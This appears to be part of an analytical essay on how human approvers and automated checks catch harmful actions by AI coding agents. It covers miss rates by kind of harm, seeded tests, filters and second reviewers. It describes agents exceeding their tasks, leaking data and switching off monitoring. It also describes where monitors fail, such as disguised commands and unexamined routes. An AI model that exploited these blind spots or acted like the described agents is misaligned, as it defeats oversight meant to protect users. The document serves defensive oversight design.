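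Habit is also harder to rule out as an explanation for misses when people approve agents' actions. The experiments that mixed one rare kind of target with common ones were designed in a way that largely ruled it out, but Claude Code users press "allow" almost every time. Someone who approves out of habit could miss every kind of harm equally, and the rarity of one kind relative to another would then hardly matter.

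The same command can be harmless or harmful depending on what the user wanted, whereas a knife in an X-ray image is a target whoever packed the bag. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, reviewers judged whether each of 125 agent actions was risky and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Yan had three people label 120 software tools by what they could do and what kind of data they handled, and their agreement was close to 0.9. The two sets of items differ, but it seems easier to agree on what an action does than on whether someone should allow it. If people disagree about what counts as a target, some apparent misses will be differences in judgment.

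The approver also has a personal reason to approve requests. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the person overseeing an agent is usually also the person using it to get something done. Refusing a request delays their own work, whereas a screener who sends a bag for a hand search mostly delays somebody else.

When dangerous requests are rare, approvers could even become stricter about ambiguous ones, as did the members of Levari's mock ethics board, who also got no feedback. Anthropic's testers became more permissive as their sessions went on, but the command they were judging was clearly dangerous, not ambiguous. Approvers could conceivably object to more borderline requests and still approve the rare dangerous one.

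### What automated checks leave for people to judge

Unlike a baggage screener, who sees every bag, a person approving an AI agent's actions may see very few of them. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts, and about half of command-line users have written rules that let some commands run without asking. When the check in auto mode blocks an action, it sends the action back to the agent, which usually looks for another way or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. At the companies that develop the most advanced AI, less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

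Such filtering changes the prevalence of each kind of harm, and can do so very unevenly. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 involve a common kind of harm and 10 a rare kind. An automated check flags 95% of the common kind, 50% of the rare kind and 0.4% of harmless actions. The 0.4% is the rate Anthropic measured on its employees' real use, but the other figures are invented.

| | Common kind | Rare kind | Harmless actions | Total |
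|---|---|---|---|---|
| All actions | 100 | 10 | 99,890 | 100,000 |
| Flagged | 95 | 5 | 400 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 5 | 99,490 | 99,500 |

One in five flagged actions is harmful, so "allow" is no longer nearly always the right answer for a person reviewing them. But the common kind of harmful action now outnumbers the rare kind by 19 to 1, up from 10 to 1 before flagging. This reviewer is in a similar position to the students who saw one kind of weapon often and the other seldom, so the visual search results apply better here than to ordinary permission prompts.

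A person who reviews the unflagged actions instead is looking for two kinds of harm that are equally common, so relative rarity has no effect. But together they make up only one action in 9,950, which is an extreme case of ordinary low prevalence.

The harms that get past a check may also be the hardest for people to judge. Anthropic tested its check on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check correctly identified the dangerous action but wrongly classified it as authorized by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request) doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history. Users can judge what they meant better than any check can, but they first have to notice that the command would overwrite the history.

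## Planning and testing review for many kinds of agent harm

The overall share of harmful requests that a team of approvers stops can hide how often the team misses the rare kinds. An invented example shows how much those misses can matter, and its numbers also help in planning tests and dividing up the work.

### One invented month of requests

Suppose a company's AI agents make 10,000 requests a month. The agent exceeds its task in 200 of these, sends secrets outside the company in 20, and switches off monitoring in 2. Every number in the table is made up, though 27% matches the rate at which players of Airport Scanner found the rarest items. The expected loss is the number of misses multiplied by the harm each miss does.

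| Kind of harm | Requests a month | Detected | Missed | Harm of one miss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeding the task | 200 | 90% | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Sending secrets outside | 20 | 60% | 8 | 10 | 80 |
| Switching off monitoring | 2 | 27% | 1.46 | 100 | 146 |
| Total | 222 | 87% | 29.46 | | 246 |

The overall detection rate is 87%, close to the rate for the most common kind. Requests to switch off monitoring make up less than 1% of the harmful requests but about 59% of the expected loss.

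Suppose training raised detection of agents exceeding their tasks from 90% to 95%. Overall detection would rise to 91%, but the expected loss would fall by only 4%. If training instead raised detection of agents switching off monitoring from 27% to 60%, the expected loss would fall by 27%, while overall detection would hardly change.

These results depend heavily on the harm weights. With the other weights unchanged, switching off monitoring causes the largest expected loss only if one miss does more than about 55 times as much harm as an exceeded task. Anthropic graded harm in real sessions from 0 to 10, where 0 was a fully reversible local change, 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 was irreversible, company-wide harm. A scale like this ranks harms, but its numbers can't serve as weights because a 10 may be thousands of times as bad as a 1.

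A team also has to measure its detection rates rather than guess them from how often each kind of harm occurs, since rarity is only one reason why they differ. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which people approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. Threats were common, making up about a third of the commands. Across 409,000 decisions, players missed 12% of obviously destructive commands, 24% of those that made lasting changes to the system, 33% of those that leaked data or ran outside code, and 35% of those that overstepped the agent's scope, for example by reading stored passwords.

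### How many tests each kind needs

Seeded tests can measure detection of each kind separately. If an approver misses a share m of some kind of harm, and each test is independent of the others, the chance of catching all of n tests is:

chance of a perfect score = (1 − m)ⁿ

With a miss rate of 10%, the chance of catching all 29 targets in 29 tests is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. A perfect score on 29 tests therefore supports a miss rate below 10% with 95% confidence. At the same confidence, supporting a miss rate below 20% takes a perfect score on 14 tests, and supporting one below 5% takes a perfect score on 59.

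Anthropic's default rules for its automated check cover more than twenty kinds of harm. Testing twenty kinds 29 times each takes 580 tests, or about six months at 100 tests a month.

Seeding an equal number of tests for each kind of harm is a better starting point than seeding them in proportion to how often each kind really occurs. With proportional seeding, 100 tests in the example would include about 90 exceeded tasks, 9 leaked secrets and 1 attempt to switch off monitoring. At that rate, it would take more than two and a half years to collect 29 tests of the rarest kind.

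Requiring a perfect score is harsh, because an approver whose true miss rate for a kind of harm is only 5% has a 23% chance of catching all 29. Allowing one miss raises the required number of tests to 46, and allowing two raises it to 61.

Finding a serious weakness takes far fewer tests than ruling one out. Suppose each kind gets five tests and approvers pass if they catch at least four. An approver who detects 90% of a kind will pass 92% of the time, and one who detects 27% will pass 2% of the time. Testing twenty kinds this way takes 100 tests, or one month. The team could spend the following months on the kinds that approvers failed and those that would do the most harm.

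If ten people share the 580 tests, each sees only about three of each kind, so the results apply to the team as a whole, not to any one person. Anthropic's study also spread its tests across people, showing each of its 1,053 testers one dangerous command. If those commands were divided equally among twenty kinds, there would be about 53 tests of each kind, enough to estimate a detection rate near 14% to within about nine percentage points.

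### What the tests should contain

Detection can vary as much within one kind of harm as between kinds. Players of the scalex.dev game missed "npm run analyze" more often than any other command. It runs whatever script the project has stored under that name, and 65% of players approved it even though the game displayed the script, which sent data to an outside server, just above the request. Players missed 53% of the three threats disguised in this way, compared with 28% of other commands that leaked data or ran outside code. The tests for each kind of harm should include both openly suspicious and disguised commands, because an approver could catch 29 out of 29 openly suspicious ones and still miss most of the disguised ones.

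Tests also need harmless counterparts, because an approver who refuses everything will catch every harmful case. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built such pairs to evaluate automated checks. In each of 102 dangerous tasks, an ordinary request led the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

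With no check, harm got through in 72% of the dangerous tasks. One AI model reduced that to 18% without information about what the tool did, but it also blocked 62% of the matching safe tasks. Much of its apparent skill therefore came from general suspicion. People can be just as suspicious. For example, players of the game blocked a routine command for clearing old build files 45% of the time.

The tests should change over time, or approvers may learn to recognise them. Anthropic dealt with the same problem when it tested its automated check. Apollo Research, a company that tests the safety of AI systems, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and shared the ones that the check missed. After improving the check, Anthropic had Apollo test it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved check caught about half of the unseen attacks that the earlier version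 had missed. Retesting only on the shared attacks could not have shown whether the check had improved more generally.

Seeded tests make harmful requests more common, and in laboratory searches people detected more targets when targets were more common. But 100 tests a month would probably have little effect on approvers. Split among twenty kinds of harm, they would include five tests of switched-off monitoring, so approvers would see 7 such requests in 10,100 instead of 2 in 10,000. In the experiments with probe trials, the lowest rate that reliably helped was 10 probes for every 150 ordinary trials. At that rate, 10,000 requests would need 667 tests of one kind. A team can run enough tests to measure misses, but probably not enough to prevent them.

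Tests at that density could also slow down the rest of the work. In Chen and Howe's experiment with letters, people took 22.8 seconds to decide that an image contained no target when the researchers added many catch trials, compared with 13.5 seconds under ordinary double reading. In their experiment with simulated tumours, the times did not differ.

### Automated checks also miss some kinds more than others

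Many companies will want an automated check to handle most requests, leaving people to catch the kinds of harm it handles poorly. Wu and colleagues compared several checks on 682 tasks covering eight kinds of harm. One check, CARE, relies mainly on fixed rules about the text of a command. Their own system, Caper, runs the command in a sealed copy of the workspace. It then gives an AI model a short report of what the command did, and the model decides whether the user's task allows it.

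The table gives the percentage of tasks that ended in harm.

| Kind of harm | No check | CARE | Caper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with code | 16.7 | 16.7 | 2.6 |
| Leaking information | 27.2 | 18.5 | 4.3 |
| Destroying the file system | 14.9 | 8.5 | 10.6 |
| Unauthorised access | 21.6 | 16.2 | 8.1 |
| Destroying data | 27.3 | 18.2 | 14.3 |
| Gaining extra privileges | 14.3 | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| Contacting outside networks | 9.6 | 19.2 | 5.8 |
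| Installing something that persists | 20.4 | 9.3 | 7.4 |

Caper cut leaks by 84% but destruction of data by only 48%. CARE was worse than Caper overall but slightly better at preventing destruction of the file system. Each system attempted each task only once, and some kinds of harm had fewer than 70 tasks, so small differences may be due to chance. These percentages are also not miss rates, because a check can't miss a harm that the agent never attempts.

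Other checks have different weak points. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks where each file's contents came from. It detected 95% of harms visible in the request and 86% of harms that depended on earlier steps. Without its record of earlier steps, it detected only 20% of the second kind.

Anthropic's check missed 17% of 52 real cases of overstepping, but only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. Because there were so few real cases, the true miss rate for overstepping could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

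Even within one kind of harm, the share of harmful actions a filter misses can vary widely. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave an early version of the same check deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling "stale" jobs when some of them belonged to other people. The harmful actions were all of one kind, in that each exceeded the user's instructions. The check missed 53% of them when the task was cancelling jobs and 93% when it was deleting stored files. More than a third of all the actions took a route that the check is designed not to examine, and it detected none of the harmful ones among them. So a team should test a filter on each route an agent can take as well as each kind of harm.

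Some checks catch certain kinds of harm late. In *StepShield* (2026), an AI model reviewed records of agents that had gone wrong. When it caught a data leak, it did so within a set number of steps 78% of the time. For attempts to gain extra privileges, the figure was 72%. These were the two hardest categories, but each had only about 18 cases.

Content moderation systems also miss some kinds of harm more often than others. In *BELLS-O* (2026), 24 systems detected an average of 78% of users' messages about self-harm and 90% of those about physical harm.

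None of these studies tested whether checks miss a kind of harm because it is rare. A check that judges each request separately can't become less likely to flag harm after a long run of harmless requests. But if its developers trained it on past incidents, which include few examples of the rare kinds, it may recognise those kinds poorly, as Albrecht and Spektor's small neural network did.

### Filtering requests before a person sees them

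Suppose the company adds a filter that looks only for attempts to switch off monitoring. It flags 100 requests a month and catches 90% of the real attempts, or 1.8 out of 2. The prevalence of real attempts is then 1.8% among the flagged requests, up from 0.02% in the full stream.

The other 0.2 attempts a month, or about one every five months, never reach a person. The filter therefore helps only if people detect enough of the attempts that do reach them:

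overall detection = filter's detection × person's detection

If the person still detects 27% of the attempts they see, overall detection falls to 24%, which is worse than having no filter. The person must detect 30% to do as well as having no filter. If they detect 60%, overall detection is 54%.

The higher prevalence should raise the detection rate. For a person with a sensitivity (d') of 3 who tries to make as few errors as possible, the criterion formula predicts a rise from 9% at a prevalence of 0.02% to 57% at 1.8%. But the filter picks out requests that look like attempts to switch off monitoring, so the harmless ones it flags will be unusually hard to tell from real attempts. If this lowered d' from 3 to 2, the person would detect only 16% of real attempts at the higher prevalence. The benefit of a filter for approvers is inferred from visual search, and nobody has measured it for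 particular kinds of agent harm.

A more sensitive filter lets fewer harms through but gives people more to review. The first stage of Anthropic's two-stage check flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of real overstepping. The second stage rechecks the flagged actions, which reduces false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. If those rates applied to all the harms in the example, people would have about 1,040 requests a month to review after the first stage alone, and about 220 after both.

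Extra requests also use up a reviewer's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* compares a system that sends a reviewer five actions a day with one that sends five hundred. Based on its model of fatigue, it argues that routine requests use the same limited attention that dangerous ones need.

One option is to send people only the cases where the filter is unsure. In a test with 120 harmful and 120 harmless actions, Hossain and colleagues' monitor missed seven harmful actions and returned "unknown" for eight other actions, six of them harmful. A person who reviewed those eight could have stopped up to six harms. Hossain and colleagues suggest this division of work but did not test it with people.

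To find out how much harm a filter misses, the company should insert some seeded tests before the filter and others after it. Tests inserted after the filter measure only the reviewer's performance, which may be good even if the filter misses a whole kind of harm.

### Specialists and second reviewers

Dividing the kinds of target between people reduced misses in visual search, but a specialist who watches only for attempts to switch off monitoring would still see just 2 real ones in 10,000 requests. It makes more sense to use the specialist after the filter, when there are 100 requests to read and one question to ask about each.

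Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who oversee agents and training them to recognise signs of fatigue. Rotation could make a specialist's work less monotonous. However, both proposals come from research on automation in general, and Mitchell and colleagues did not test them on approvers.

In the example, adding a second reviewer would reduce the expected loss from 246 to about 141 if the two reviewers missed requests independently, but not at all if they always missed the same ones.

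Two reviewers are likely to miss some of the same things. Chen and Howe describe this overlap in pairs of laboratory searchers, and Anthropic's testers and automated check also tended to miss the same commands.

A company can measure how much the two reviewers' misses overlap by giving both the same seeded tests. With 29 tests of switched-off monitoring, about 15 should get past both reviewers if their errors are independent, and about 21 if they always miss the same ones.

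The second reviewer could look only for leaked secrets and switched-off monitoring. If their misses were independent of the first reviewer's, the expected loss would fall to about 159, giving most of the benefit of a full second review. Concentrating on the rare kinds might also make the two reviewers' misses less similar, but nobody has tested this with approvers.

### Separate questions and standing rules

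In laboratory searches, a checklist that named each target reduced misses of rare kinds but made the searches take much longer. No known study has tested such a checklist on people who approve agents' actions.

The closest evidence on review time comes from Hossain and colleagues, who gave people fuller information but did not ask them separate questions. People took a median of 16 seconds to decide with a short description, 39 seconds with the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps, and 33 seconds when a sentence also stated the combined consequence. At these speeds, reviewing 10,000 requests would take about 45, 107 and 92 hours, respectively. People also rated both fuller displays as much more demanding than the short description.

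If each question took three seconds, asking separately about twenty kinds of harm would add a minute to the review of every request, or 167 hours a month, which is more than a full-time job. Asking these questions only about the 100 requests that the filter flags would add an hour and 40 minutes.

Automated checks can answer separate questions with less effort. Wu and colleagues told Caper's AI model to consider several matters separately, including the scope of the task, access to passwords, changes to security controls, and effects that would appear only later. They did not compare this with a single overall question, so it is unclear how much difference the instruction itself made. When another model did the checking with the same instructions but saw only the request and the command, 18.6% of tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% with no check and 6.7% with Caper. This suggests that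 a checklist helps little if the checker lacks the facts needed to answer it.

Getting people to think about each kind in advance can also backfire. In Yan's experiment, people who set rules beforehand blocked only 40% of overreaching actions, compared with 60% for people who decided on every action. Most of the rules were "ask", which postponed the decisions, and people then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw. They had fewer requests to answer (10.9 on average instead of 18), but they did not reliably save time when the time spent setting rules was included. Some people in this group joined after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison less reliable.

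With a firm "never" rule, nobody has to decide later whether to allow the action. The few such rules that people set automatically blocked 31 overreaching actions. Anthropic's check is similarly meant never to approve data leaks, so a user who wants such an action has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. For the company in the example, a ban on switching off monitoring may be more reliable than asking a tired person twice a month, provided the system recognises the attempt. The few legitimate cases could go through a separate procedure.

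### Evidence for each recommendation

Most of these recommendations apply findings from other settings to approvers. "Tested elsewhere" covers experiments on visual search and on automated checks.

| Recommendation | Evidence | Cost or limit in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate expected loss for each kind | Inferred | The harm weights are judgments |
| Use seeded tests to measure misses | Tested on approvers, but without separate results for each kind | 100 tests for a first look at twenty kinds |
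| Pair each test with a harmless twin | Tested elsewhere | Twice as many added requests |
| Show the user's instructions and earlier steps | Tested on approvers | About 62 more hours a month |
| Filter for the rarest kind before human review | Inferred | One attempt every five months never reaches a person |
| Give the flagged requests to a specialist | Inferred; dividing the kinds was tested elsewhere | Flagged harmless requests may be hard to tell from harmful ones |
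| Ask a separate question about each kind | Tested elsewhere | 167 hours for all requests, under two hours for flagged ones |
| Have a second reviewer look only for rare kinds | Inferred | No benefit if both reviewers miss the same requests |
| Rotate reviewers | Inferred | Extra training |
| Ban the worst kind outright | Inferred | Works only if the system recognises the attempt |
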